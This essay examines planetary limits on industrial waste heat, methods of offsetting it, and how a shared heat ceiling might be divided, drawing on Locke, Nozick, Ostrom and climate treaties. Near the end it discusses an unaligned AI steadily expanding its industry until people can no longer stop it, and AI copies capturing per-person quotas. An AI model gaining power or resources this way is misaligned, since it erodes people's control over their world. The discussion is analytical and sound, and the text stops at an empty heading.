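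Some surfaces can also send heat directly to space. Clear air is nearly transparent to infrared between about 8 and 13 micrometres, and engineers have made roof coatings that radiate mainly in this range. Ordinary ground already radiates well there, so such a roof cools the planet mostly by reflecting sunlight. But by a rough calculation, a panel at 77 °C under dry, clear skies would send about 140 watts per square metre more to space through this range than the ground it covers. The company could get rid of 1 PW with about 7 million square kilometres of these panels, nearly the area of Australia, without reducing the sunlight anyone else receives.

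### A shade in space

A sunshade blocks light before it reaches Earth. Sunlight in space carries 1,361 watts per square metre, but Earth would have reflected 30% of it anyway, so each square metre of shade prevents about 950 watts of heating. The area needed is:

10¹⁵ watts ÷ 950 watts per square metre ≈ 1.05 × 10¹² square metres ≈ 1 million square kilometres

The shade would sit near a point called L1, about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth towards the sun, where an object can keep pace with Earth. The sun appears as a disc, so the shadow spreads out on its way to Earth and about a sixth of it misses. Sunlight also pushes on the shade, so a lightweight one would have to sit closer to the sun, where more of its shadow would miss. At 2.4 million kilometres from Earth, only a third of the shadow would fall on Earth, and the shade would need an area of about 3 million square kilometres.

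*A Zero-Radiation Pressure Sunshade for Supporting Climate Change Mitigation* (2021) considers materials weighing 4 to 40 grams per square metre. At that weight, 3 million square kilometres of shade would weigh 12 to 120 million tonnes, less than a hundredth of the mass of the hardware needed to move 600 TW of computing into space. *Deflective Sunshades* (2026) identifies mass as the main constraint. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) describes a proposal to tether the shade to a counterweight, which could cut the mass a hundredfold if anyone could make a strong enough tether. The Royal Society cites cost estimates of $1 trillion to $20 trillion for space mirrors.

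### Removing carbon dioxide

The company could also make it easier for heat to escape by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. The forcing depends on the logarithm of the concentration, so the company has to lower the concentration from today's 423 parts per million to C, where:

3.93 × log₂(423 ÷ C) = 1.96

This gives a C of about 300 parts per million, close to the pre-industrial level. The air would have to lose nearly 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Oceans and plants would release some of what they hold as the concentration fell, so the company might have to capture twice that amount, or about 50 years of present emissions. At 7 billion joules per tonne, a plausible figure for capture machines, this would take as much energy as the company's reactors release in five months.

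Hein and Rudelle are much less hopeful in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020). They treat greenhouse warming as permanent because cooling the world by a fraction of a degree this way would take at least a century of massive capture. That is reasonable for an economy of today's size, but an industry using 50 times as much energy could do the capture much faster.

Carbon removal is the only one of these methods that also makes the sea less acidic, and its effect lasts without constant upkeep. But the company can only do it once. The carbon dioxide people have added causes about 2.3 watts per square metre of forcing, so removing all of it would offset only 1.2 PW of waste heat.

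| Method | What offsetting 1 PW would take |
|---|---|
| Silica particles | 10 million tonnes a year, 500 aircraft |
| Sulphur dioxide | 12–24 million tonnes a year |
| Sea salt in clouds | 3–50 million tonnes a year |
| White surfaces | 17 million square kilometres |
| Hot panels radiating to space | 7 million square kilometres under clear skies |
| Sunshade | 1–3 million square kilometres |
| Carbon dioxide removal | up to 2,000 billion tonnes, once |

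### Keeping up with growth

Hein and Rudelle calculate that a sunshade blocking 2% of sunlight would triple the largest economy the planet can bear, in a scenario with fusion power and 5 °C of greenhouse warming. At 2% annual growth, the economy would go from the old limit to the new one in less than a century. They also somewhat overstate the gain, because they count all the blocked light as room for waste heat, including the 30% that Earth would have reflected.

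If industry doubled every year, an offset that doubled the heat ceiling would delay reaching it by one year. An industry that started at 1 PW would reach 128 PW after seven doublings, more than all the sunlight Earth now absorbs. Offsetting would harm crops and reduce the output of other people's solar panels well before that. Even at lower doses, stratospheric particles reduce solar output to some extent, and *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems* (2025) models their effect hour by hour. Offsetting could plausibly raise the ceiling by a petawatt or two, but a ceiling would still be needed.

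### What a restored average leaves out

Even if the company restored the global average temperature exactly, rainfall would still change. The reactors mostly heat the air, whereas about two thirds of the sunlight removed would have been absorbed by the ground and sea, where much of its energy would have evaporated water. Removing 1.96 watts per square metre of absorbed sunlight would therefore reduce the energy absorbed at the surface by about 1.3 watts per square metre. Evaporation uses about 80 watts per square metre worldwide, so if most of that reduction came from evaporation, global rainfall would fall by a little over 1%.

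Climate models show a similar problem when dimmer sunlight offsets carbon dioxide. In one experiment of the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project, researchers quadrupled carbon dioxide in twelve models and dimmed the sun until the planet's energy was back in balance. The average temperature returned almost to normal, but the tropics ended up 0.3 °C too cool and the poles 0.8 °C too warm. Rainfall fell by about 4.5% worldwide and by 5–7% in several monsoon regions. The forcing in that experiment was about four times as large as 1 PW of heat, so offsetting 1 PW would, in proportion, again reduce global rainfall by about 1%. Offsetting waste heat should also leave temperatures uneven, because reactors run through the night and the polar winter, when there is little or no sunlight to remove.

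Particles have side effects that dimming the sun does not. Sulphate droplets absorb infrared and warm the stratosphere. *Direct Radiative Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosols on the Tropical Troposphere* (2025) finds that particle layers alter tropical rain independently of the surface cooling they cause. The droplets also provide surfaces for reactions that destroy ozone. Silica is less reactive, but nobody has tested it in the stratosphere at anything like this scale.

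Injecting only near the equator, or in only one hemisphere, could shift the tropical rains, so recent simulations use injections at 30° north and south. Reflecting sunlight doesn't affect ocean acidity, so a company burning coal would still make the sea more acidic.

The rule helps the company's neighbours least. If all the reactors stood in a region the size of the Sahara, that region would warm by 9 to 14 °C, using the same scaling as before. The particles would remove only about 2 watts per square metre there, so the region would still warm by perhaps 7 to 12 °C.

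### Termination shock

If the company stopped releasing particles while its reactors kept running, the particles would fall out within a year or two and the warming they had offset would appear. This rapid warming is called termination shock. The Royal Society expects at least half of it within ten years. For a 1 PW offset, half is about 0.75 °C, and warming by that much in a decade would be nearly three times the recent rate. Many ecosystems could not adapt that fast. A pause of up to a year would do much less harm, because the oceans take time to warm.

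*The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic model of the problem, treats the hidden warming as a debt. Ending a programme soon after it starts does little damage, but at first the damage from ending it grows faster than the debt. Nobody can clear the debt quickly when it comes from greenhouse gases.

Unlike greenhouse warming, waste heat stops when the company shuts down its reactors. If the reactors shut down whenever the offset failed, there would be little or no sudden warming. A regulator could require an automatic shutdown, much as reactors already have for loss of cooling. This gives offsetting waste heat an advantage over using particles to mask greenhouse warming, but only if someone can force the company to shut down.

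Without that, the offset gives its operator power over everyone else. The company could threaten to ground its aircraft unless it got its way on an unrelated matter. The threat would be believable because carrying it out would save the company money, and an owner made up of machines might barely notice the heat. The farmer, whose crops would fail, could not make a similar threat.

Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that termination shock is less likely than people assume, because a few powerful countries could keep spare equipment and take over. This would work well for particles if states could afford the 500 aircraft and fly them without interference. A sunshade would be much harder to replace, and whoever steered it could remove the shade within days or weeks. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (2026) recommends systems that can shut down quickly in an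 emergency but can also phase down over years to a decade. If such a system were offsetting waste heat, the reactors would have to phase down on the same schedule.

### Trials and politics in 2025 and 2026

Practical work is still on a very small scale. Harvard's planned stratospheric experiment, SCoPEx, ended without releasing any material. In a recent outdoor trial, sea-salt spray raised the number of particles at cloud-base height, but no trial has yet shown that spraying brightens clouds. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending £57 million on a programme that includes small outdoor experiments, and another British funder is spending £10 million on modelling. The Royal Society believes these make up the largest national commitment in the world.

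Private funding has grown too. Stardust raised $60 million in 2025, the year Florida banned releases intended to alter the weather or climate. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) notes that scientists and the public are critical of companies that act without oversight. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (November 2026) reports on a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders.

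Governments have not agreed on who may decide whether to use climate cooling technologies. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, argues that states and companies increasingly pursue them for strategic advantage while regulation lags behind. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) offers four scenarios set in 2036 so that policymakers can test their plans.

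It's also unclear how many actors could do this alone. Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, suggest that private groups might do it with many small balloons. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports research finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the world's temperature. That may well be true of today's actors, but a company using 50 times as much energy as humanity does now would have far greater means.

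### Paying for the side effects

The main argument for offsetting is that it is cheap. The Royal Society estimates that particle injection would cost a few tens of billions of dollars a year per degree of cooling, so offsetting 1.5 °C might cost $30 billion to $80 billion a year. If the company's reactors were 33% efficient and it sold the electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour, it would earn about $29 trillion a year, and the offset would cost less than 0.3% of that. If the reactors were going to run anyway, most people would probably be much better off with the particles than without them.

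Capable AI might also improve the design, by finding better particles or adjusting the injections as the climate responds. Researchers have already tested automatic controllers in climate models. But some of these controllers rely on their designers knowing in advance how the model will respond, which nobody knows for the real planet, and the best injection latitudes vary from model to model. Better AI could reduce this uncertainty. It could still adjust only a few injection sites and seasons, while rainfall matters in thousands of places, so some people would probably be worse off under any design. It would also need a target temperature, and people disagree about what that should be.

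The farmer can reply that balancing the total watts doesn't cancel the effects on particular places. A company that floods one field and drains another owes something to both owners, even though the average water level hasn't changed. The farmer can also reject the comparison with a world where the reactors run without an offset. That comparison makes sense for greenhouse gases already in the air, but the company is choosing to add new heat, so the farmer would compare the offset with a world where the company never built the reactors.

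Compensation might settle many of these claims. If the side effects did damage worth 1% of today's world economic output, roughly $1.2 trillion a year, the company could pay for all of it with about 4% of its revenue. Deciding whom to pay would be harder. The Royal Society shows four simulations of the temperature in Beijing under the same injection programme, differing only in natural variability. Over ten years, Beijing warms in some and cools in others. Changes in rainfall are even harder to attribute, so a farmer whose rains failed might wait decades for proof that the particles were the cause. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (2026) examines how soon the effects would show.

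A workable scheme would therefore have to pay people according to the harm that models predict, before anyone can prove it, and let an independent body choose the models. The company would have to set the money aside in advance, since its promise would be worth little once it could threaten to stop the offset. Even then, some people would refuse any payment for a changed monsoon. Requiring everyone's consent would let one person block the project, while a majority vote would let the winners impose the losses on the rest.

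## Whether a shared atmosphere or heat budget can be divided

The desert company would rather not depend on anyone's vote, so it might propose dividing the atmosphere like land. Each holder could use its share as it liked, and the farmer could keep their own share cool. People have successfully divided pastures, fishing rights and radio frequencies, so the idea is worth testing. Holders could try to divide the atmosphere physically, divide the rights to use it, or divide liability for the harm they do through it.

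### Fences, quotas and liability

Economists call a good excludable if its owner can keep other people from using it, and rival if one person's use leaves less for others. A loaf of bread is both, and the light from a lighthouse is neither. *Revisiting the Commons*, a 1999 review by Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, uses the term common-pool resource for anything that is rival but hard to exclude people from. Its examples include groundwater and the atmosphere.

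The atmosphere's room for added heat fits this description once holders accept a ceiling. If the ceiling is 600 TW, every terawatt the company releases is one that nobody else may release. The resulting temperature, by contrast, is what economists call a public good, or a public bad if people dislike it. Billions of people can live at the same global temperature without using any of it up, and nobody can keep a neighbour from doing so.

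Holders can divide a commons' room for heat into quotas, each a right to add a set amount of heat or pollutant. They can't divide the resulting level, such as the global temperature, because it is a single state of the commons that every holder has to live with.

| Commons | Fence off a part? | Divide rights to use it? | Divide liability for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | No, winds spread it | Yes, in watts | By share of the warming, rarely for a particular loss |
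| Carbon dioxide | No, it mixes worldwide | Yes, in total tonnes | By share of the warming, rarely for a particular loss |
| Ozone layer | No | Yes, in tonnes of each chemical | Hard, because chlorine from different makers is identical and acts decades later |
| Oceans | Seabed and some fish, but not the water | Yes, for fishing and mining | Easy for an oil spill, hard for acidity |
| Sunlight | Yes on the ground, no above the air | Yes, for shades and reflecting particles | Easy for a neighbour's shadow, hard for changed rain |

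Dividing a resource into plots works best for sunlight and the seabed, because a solar panel catches only the light that falls on its own plot and ore stays where it is. Coastal states control fishing and mining up to 200 nautical miles from shore, but warmer or more acidic water crosses that boundary.

Better technology might make it possible to enclose more of the environment. Rose (2009), in *Liberty, Property, Environmentalism*, describes the conventional view that the atmosphere and oceans are too large or diffuse for anyone to own. Paniagua (2020), in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods*, explains that whether people can be excluded from a good depends on the technology and institutions of the time. Barbed wire, for example, made it cheap to enclose the American prairie. A sealed, air-conditioned city would similarly enclose a small piece of climate, but it would only protect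 the people inside from the heat outside. Its cooling machines and power stations would still warm everyone else, so the wall would not divide the atmosphere in the way the company proposes.

Liability looks more promising, because it seems to remove the need for a ceiling. If each holder had to pay for all the harm its heat did, it would release heat only when the output was worth more than the harm. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick applies roughly this test to pollution. A polluting activity should go ahead if the people who benefit could compensate everyone it harms and still be better off, and they should then actually compensate them.

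Nozick also points out that if a polluter costs each American twenty cents, nobody will sue, however large the total. The same would be true of heat. A holder releasing 6 TW warms the world by about 0.01 °C. If each degree did damage worth 1% of world output, the holder would owe $12 billion a year, or about $1.50 a person. Nozick's remedy is to let any lawyer sue on behalf of the public and keep whatever people don't claim. The holder could easily pay, since its reactors would sell about $175 billion of electricity a year at one cent per kilowatt-hour.

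Suing over the farmer's failed crop would be much harder, because nobody could show which holder's heat caused it, or whether heat caused it at all. Fennell (2007), in *Property and Half-Torts*, distinguishes a risky activity from a harmful outcome. Courts could therefore charge for each watt without waiting for proof of each loss. Someone would then have to decide what a degree of warming costs, and people who value a stable climate differently would disagree about that as much as they disagree about the ceiling. A higher price per watt would lead to a cooler planet, so liability still requires a shared decision about how much warming to allow.

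### One set of shares, three temperatures

Suppose holders agree on the 1 °C ceiling of 0.6 PW and divide it in proportion to ownership. A holder with 1% of the world may then release 6 TW of heat, a little under a third of the power humanity now uses. So far this works like a fishing quota, in that the holder can use its share, rent it out or leave it unused.

But the holders may not agree on 1 °C. Some own ports and farms and want no more than 0.2 °C. Others own machines in cold regions and would accept 5 °C. At 0.6 PW per degree, the quotas are:

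| Preferred warming | Ceiling | Quota for a 1% holder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 °C | 120 TW | 1.2 TW |
| 1 °C | 600 TW | 6 TW |
| 5 °C | 3,000 TW | 30 TW |

The holder gets exactly 1% in every case. People can use ownership shares to divide a ceiling, but they need some other basis for choosing which ceiling to use.

Holders could try to settle the matter by voting with their shares. Suppose owners of 40% of the world want 0.2 °C, owners of 35% want 1 °C, and owners of 25% want 5 °C. The result depends on the voting rule:

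| Rule | Warming | Quota for a 1% holder |
|---|---|---|
| The largest group decides | 0.2 °C | 1.2 TW |
| A majority of shares decides | 1 °C | 6 TW |
| Average of the preferences, weighted by share | 1.7 °C | 10 TW |
| Any group can block added heat | 0.2 °C | 1.2 TW |
| Any group can block a limit on heat | 5 °C | 30 TW |

The quota varies by a factor of 25 between rows, even though nobody's property changes. Using the average also gives owners a reason to exaggerate, since the owners of 25% of the property could raise it to almost 5 °C by claiming to want 18 °C. Treaties tend to resemble the last row, because a state that refuses to sign has no duty to limit its heat. Giving each person one vote, regardless of property, could produce another result.

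Trading quotas would help a little. Under the 1 °C ceiling, the owners who want 0.2 °C hold quotas for 240 TW. If they left these unused, warming would stop at 0.6 °C. To reach 0.2 °C, they would have to buy out another 240 TW, enough to produce about $7 trillion of electricity a year. Everyone else would get the cooler climate without paying, so each of these owners would prefer to let the others buy. Trading also could only lower warming below the ceiling, since the owners who want 5 °C can't buy permission to exceed it.

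The economist J. H. Dales proposed that governments sell transferable rights to pollute. Nozick called the plan elegant but regretted that it needed a "central decision as to the desirable total amount of pollution". This was a serious drawback for Nozick, who wanted to leave as much as possible to private property, but a central decision about the total amount of heat seems unavoidable.

### The argument that large holders impose on everyone

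The farmer's complaint can be set out in steps:

1. A large industrial holder releases enough added heat, or enough long-lived gas, to change the global climate by more than a trivial amount.
2. Everyone else has to live in that climate, because nobody can leave the planet or shut the climate out at a reasonable cost.
3. Most of them have not agreed to the change.
4. To change the conditions that other people depend on, by more than a trivial amount and without their agreement, is to impose on them.
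5. Therefore every large industrial holder imposes on all the others.

This argument shows only that owning the desert doesn't settle whether the company may operate there, because the effects spread beyond it. It doesn't yet show that the company does anything wrong, since people constantly impose on each other, for example by building houses that block a view or by having children who will need schools. The argument also doesn't apply to an industry that runs on wind, or one far enough from Earth.

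The company could deny the first premise by saying that 0.01 °C of warming is trivial. Ostrom and colleagues (1999) describe the climate as largely self-healing until human actions pass some threshold. If that were true of heat, holders who stayed below the threshold would do no harm. But warming is roughly proportional to added heat, and the farmer's $1.50 is only a small part of the $12 billion total. The objection does protect the farmer, whose tractor releases perhaps a ten-billionth as much heat as the company. No sharp line separates the two, but a rule could set one.

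The company could also reply by paying for everyone's losses, and then say that it leaves nobody worse off. This would remove much of the complaint, but it would still force the farmer to sell at a price the farmer didn't choose. The company could also abuse the bargaining by planning reactors it had no use for, then charging its neighbours for agreeing not to build them. Nozick compares this kind of deal to a protection racket, because the buyers would be just as well off if the seller didn't exist. In his view, a seller may charge only for what it actually gives up.

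Consent is harder to establish. *Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982) examines when someone has imposed a risk on people and when they have accepted it. Someone who buys a cheap house beside an airport has arguably accepted the noise, but the farmer has not accepted a warmer planet by staying on it, because there is nowhere else to go. Buying the company's electricity is also weak evidence of consent, since refusing would not make the farm cooler. A government might consent on the farmer's behalf, which is how most people come to live under rules they didn't personally agree to, but that works only if the farmer's government has a real say.

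The company's best defence is that its benefits spread as well. Its data centers may lead to medicines that eventually reach everyone, and cheap energy may make the farmer richer. If everyone gained more than they lost, few people would have much to complain about. But the company can withhold electricity from people who don't pay for it, and they get the heat either way. The people who gain most may not be the ones who lose. The company would also have to show that the benefits require this much heat, since wind power or an orbital site might provide most of them with less heat.

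The argument therefore gives the farmer a reasonable claim to a say in setting the level. It supports a veto much less, because one farmer could then impose a cooler, poorer world on people who preferred a warmer, richer one.

### Locke, Nozick and Railton on property

Texts defending strong property rights support the company less than might be expected. John Locke argues in the *Second Treatise* (1689) that people come to own parts of a common world by working on them, where there is "enough, and as good left in common for others". He writes that nobody is injured when another person takes a long drink from a river and leaves a whole river behind. Human industry still leaves enough for others at 20 TW out of 600, but it would not at 590 TW.

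A fixed ceiling on waste heat creates a puzzle for Locke's condition that anyone who takes from a common resource must leave enough for others. Taking the last terawatt is wrong because it leaves nothing for anyone else. Taking the second-to-last is then also wrong, because it leaves only a terawatt that nobody may take. The same reasoning applies to every earlier terawatt, so nobody may release any heat.

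Nozick avoids this with a weaker condition. Taking something is permissible if it doesn't make others worse off, even if it leaves them less to take. A taker who does make others worse off must compensate them. In his example, the owner of a desert water hole may not charge whatever he likes if all the other water holes dry up, even though he didn't cause that. His property right included this limit from the start. The limit covers the combined effects of owners' actions as well as the effects of each owner's alone, so it applies to a hundred holders who jointly overheat the planet. On this view, the company's right to run its reactors would shrink as other holders approached the ceiling.

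How far it would shrink depends on what "worse off" means. Nozick compares people's situation with how they would fare without private property, which is far below what a society with property can produce, and he expects his condition to be violated only in catastrophes. A farmer with modern seed, medicine and machinery might still be above that baseline after 1 °C of warming, so one degree might not violate the condition, though ten degrees surely would.

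Ordinary property rights are stricter than this, because they forbid crossing someone's boundary even if the owner can bear the loss. Railton (1985) argues in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* that Lockean rights, applied seriously to pollution, would severely restrict the freedom their supporters value. Heat from the company's reactors reaches every farm in the world, but so does heat from the farmer's tractor, and a rule against all such crossings would ban both. Railton also argues that Lockean theories may be too lenient about risks that never turn into damage. If a company releases 600 TW on the bet that the climate is insensitive, and is right, it will have damaged little property despite having put everyone's climate at risk.

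Another of Locke's models fits the atmosphere better. He notes that English villages kept some land in common by agreement, and that no one could enclose any of it without the other commoners' consent. One reason he gives is that the land left after an enclosure would not be as good to them as the whole had been. A heat treaty would make the atmosphere this kind of commons, under rules its users had agreed to, but they would still have to decide what those rules should be.

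### Equal shares for each person

Dividing quotas by ownership favours people who already own a lot. Many writers would divide them equally among people, since nobody made the atmosphere. Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, reaches a similar result from Locke's condition that people who take natural resources must leave enough and as good for others. He argues that once all the world's natural resources have been taken, each person has a right to an equal share of the resources' value. Owners would pay that value into a global fund, and everyone would draw equally from it.

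*A Georgist Approach to Emissions Rights* (2024) treats the atmosphere's ability to absorb greenhouse gases as a scarce natural resource that earns rent, as land does. A limited capacity for waste heat would earn rent too. If heat quotas rented for a tenth of the electricity revenue they made possible, 600 TW would bring in roughly $1.8 trillion a year, a little over $200 per person. Setting the right rent is part of the difficulty. In *Liberty and Justice for All*, Tideman (2006) would use market prices where they exist and disinterested experts elsewhere, with boycotts against the worst offenders. A boycott might have little effect on a quota holder whose machines supply everything it needs.

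If people received the quotas themselves, 600 TW would give each person 73 kilowatts, while average energy use today is about 2.4 kilowatts per person. Nearly everyone would have a large surplus to rent out, and a company releasing 100 TW would need the quotas of about 1.4 billion people. The scheme would also have to define a person. If each copy of an AI system counted as one, whoever could make copies fastest would soon control most of the quotas.

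Carbon dioxide is harder to share equally, because people have already used up so much of the room for it. Pierrehumbert (2013), in *Cumulative Carbon and Just Allocation of the Global Carbon Commons*, takes 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon as the total that gives an even chance of staying below 2 °C. He says negotiators must agree on the tolerable warming before anyone can calculate shares. He finds that North America would use up its equal share around 2025 if the count starts in 2000, but that it exceeded its share in 1970 if the count includes all past emissions.

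Pierrehumbert contrasts carbon with a fishery, which can supply a catch every year forever. For carbon "there is no sustainable catch", so everyone eventually has to stop emitting it. Heat is more like fish, because the planet sheds it continuously. Heat quotas would therefore have to last indefinitely, so a bad first division would do more harm than it would for carbon.

Past emissions affect heat quotas. If today's greenhouse forcing held steady, it would use up all the room under a 2 °C limit on total warming. The countries that burned the most coal and oil have therefore left less room for other countries' reactor heat as well as their carbon dioxide. Dividing only the heat equally would ignore this.

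Other philosophers object to equal emissions per person. Henry Shue thinks the poor should not have to give up emissions they need to survive so that the rich can keep emissions that provide luxuries. Simon Caney argues against a separate fairness rule for emissions, because people care about the heating, food and transport that emissions make possible. Someone with plenty of hydropower needs fewer emissions to live equally well. *Natural Resources and the Demands of Equality* rejects both equal shares of the benefits of natural resources in general and the arguments for treating those resources as a special case.

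Shue's objection is serious for carbon dioxide, because a strict carbon limit leaves little room beyond basic needs. It is much weaker for heat, because 73 kilowatts is far more than anyone needs to live comfortably. Caney's objection applies to both. Equal quotas also ignore differences in harm. *The Challenge of Climate Change* points out that harm depends on where people live and how well they have prepared. With the same quota, a farmer on a flooding coast and one on a cold plateau would suffer very different losses.

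### Hardin and Ostrom on managing a commons

Fair quotas are no use if holders ignore them. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin is pessimistic about voluntary restraint. He imagines herders sharing a pasture. Each gets the full value of an extra cow but suffers only part of the damage from overgrazing, so they all keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined. He describes pollution as the same problem in reverse, since people put something in instead of taking it out, and one of his examples is waste heat in water.

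Hardin thought private property could protect a pasture, but that air and water "cannot readily be fenced". He therefore called for laws or taxes, which he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". A warmer planet affects everyone, so under this approach a farmer would have a vote, and a company would get no extra votes for its property. He also accepted that the rules might be unfair, because "injustice is preferable to total ruin".

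The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied commons that people had managed to protect. She and her colleagues agree that a valuable resource open to everyone tends to be overused, but they argue that its users can prevent this. In one comparison of grasslands, about a tenth of the land was degraded in Mongolia, where herders had kept their traditional shared pastures. About three quarters was degraded in the neighbouring part of Russia, where the state had imposed collective farms, and over a third in the neighbouring part of China, where the state had also imposed collectives but later divided the pasture among households. In Nepal, farmers at the far end of irrigation systems grew more crops a year when farmers owned the system than when the government did, even though the government had built better dams.

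The Pacific halibut fishery is the case that bears most directly on heat. Catch limits protected the fish for decades. For most of that time, before individual quotas were introduced, fishers raced to catch as much as they could before the total ran out, which wasted money and endangered crews. A heat ceiling without quotas would probably start a similar race to build reactors before others used up the allowance.

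The way governments hand out the quotas could also start a race to build. Ostrom and colleagues observe that such rights usually go to people already using the resource, so latecomers must pay or stay out. If holders expected a treaty to base quotas on past heat output, each would have a reason to build as much as possible before it was signed.

The review gives several reasons why global commons are harder to manage than local ones. Global commons have more users with less in common, affect one another, and change faster than people can learn from mistakes. Treaties need every party's agreement, so some governments hold out for special privileges. People who ruin a pasture may also be able to move to another, but they can't move to another planet.

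Some of these problems might be milder for heat. A dozen holders could negotiate more easily than the six billion people alive in 1999, and power stations are easier to count than fish. *Design Principles for Global Commons* concludes that Ostrom's lessons largely apply to global resources, with some changes. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* goes further, arguing that the underlying logic is the same at local and global scales.

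Even so, Hardin's view seems more accurate for a fast industrial build-up. The successful groups in Ostrom's research mostly depended on their resource, expected to use it for a long time and could watch each other. Large holders could watch each other, but some may not need a habitable planet, and a rival that doubles its industry every year leaves little time to build trust. A small group of holders might also agree easily because it had excluded the farmer.

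### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the best evidence that countries can divide limits on a global pollutant. According to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), from the UN's World Meteorological Organization, it is one of the few treaties that every country has ratified. Countries adopted it in 1987, two years after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

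The treaty based quotas on past use. Industrial countries had to freeze their production and consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons at 1986 levels, then halve them by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments changed this to a complete phase-out by 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms a person got a ten-year delay and had until 2010 to stop. *Expanding the Watch*, also from WMO, describes the Multilateral Fund, which helps these developing countries meet their obligations. Members also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, so that staying out cost a country more than joining.

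Russia and several other former Soviet states missed their limits. They were still producing or using chlorofluorocarbons after 1996, and stopped only with foreign money. In 2018, researchers reported that concentrations in the air showed emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Countries were reporting almost no production, so someone was cheating, but no one knew who until measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again once the authorities there acted.

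Countries have largely kept to the limits, but the banned chemicals last for decades. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* reports that the ozone layer is projected to return to 1980 levels in 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. A 2016 amendment extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced the banned chemicals but are strong greenhouse gases. Carbon News reports that 164 parties have ratified the amendment, which should avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

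The Montreal Protocol avoided the hardest problem a heat treaty would face, which is setting a limit among parties that want different temperatures. Almost nobody wants more ultraviolet light, so countries had little reason to argue about the level. The final limit for chlorofluorocarbons was close to zero, so countries had to negotiate only how long each could take to stop, not permanent shares of pollution. Manufacturers also had substitutes. A heat limit would have to be well above zero, so countries would have to divide lasting shares of it, and no substitute exists for energy itself.

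### National carbon budgets

Carbon dioxide is a closer comparison, and the results are worse. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrial countries emission quotas for 2008–2012, mostly as percentages of what they had emitted in 1990. The European Union had to cut emissions by 8% and Canada by 6%, while Russia could return to its 1990 level and Australia could exceed its own by 8%. Countries bargained over these numbers rather than deriving them from an agreed temperature. The United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada withdrew when it was clearly going to miss its target. The countries that stayed in met their quotas, some by buying credits. Russia had a large surplus quota to sell because its economy had collapsed after 1990. Global carbon dioxide emissions still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, mostly in countries without quotas.

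In the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries agreed to keep warming well below 2 °C, but each chooses its own contribution. Their pledges have so far added up to more warming than the goal allows, and the agreement has no rule for deciding whose pledge is too small.

Some countries have set themselves both a total and a timetable. Since 2008, British law has required the government to set a carbon budget for every five-year period. The committee that advises the government based the original 2050 target partly on equal emissions per person. Emissions were about 1%, 14% and 15% below the first three budgets, but later budgets are much tighter. The 2008 recession and the pandemic helped reduce emissions, and the budgets exclude emissions from making the goods Britain imports.

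The size of such a quota depends heavily on the chosen warming limit. In 2020, an official advisory council in Germany calculated the country's share of the world's remaining carbon dioxide budget in proportion to its population. The share was 6.7 billion tonnes for a limit of 1.75 °C, and 4.2 billion for 1.5 °C, with a lower chance of staying within the limit. The government adopted neither figure, but the Constitutional Court used the larger one in 2021 when it ruled that the country's climate law left too many of the emissions cuts until after 2030.

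A heat treaty would be easier to police than any of these, but there would be far less time to put it in place. Phasing out chlorofluorocarbons worldwide took 23 years from the signing of the Montreal Protocol, while an industry that doubled every year would go from a tenth of the heat ceiling to all of it in a little over three. Holders would have to agree on the ceiling and the quotas while industry was still small, before the heat had affected any of them.

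## Whether a fair share protects people who need a habitable Earth

Suppose the holders agree on a division that gives people most of the world. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers a case in which people control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals people don't share, controls 1%. He argues that people could expect to keep about 99% of the influence over the long-term future. His argument assumes that for any strategy the AI might use, an equally large group of people could use a similar one to gain "a similar amount of flexible influence over the future". Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it.

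The argument comes from Jessica Taylor's work on games in which the players' payoffs always add up to one. If people split into 99 groups, each as large as the AI, and every group copies what the AI does, the hundred players are in identical positions. Each should then end up with a hundredth of the influence.

This protects people's proportion of the total, which is what Christiano cares about most. In comments reproduced in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, he says that people care about their fraction of influence over the future as well as their wealth. In the discussion below his 2019 essay, Wei Dai points out that Christiano's assumption can be read in two ways. It may mean only that people capture a similar amount of influence, or it may also mean that this influence leads to an acceptable outcome. The stronger reading doesn't follow from the weaker one, and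 heat shows why. If all hundred players increase their industry together, people's share never changes:

| Heat per player | World total | Eventual warming | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 TW | 20 TW | 0.03 °C | 99% |
| 6 TW | 600 TW | 1 °C | 99% |
| 12 TW | 1,200 TW | 2 °C | 99% |
| 59 TW | 5,900 TW | 10 °C | 99% |

In the last row, people own nearly everything and their industry produces 99% of the heat, but heatwaves would at times kill healthy adults in most inhabited places.

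People could stop copying, but then they would lose their share. Suppose total heat reaches 400 TW and people hold theirs at 396 TW, while the AI doubles its 4 TW every year. After seven years the AI releases 512 TW, more than half of the total, and the eventual warming is 1.5 °C. In the first year, people have 99% of the world's industry and could easily stop the AI if they agreed to, but after seven years it would be much harder.

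### Exceptions that bear on the environment

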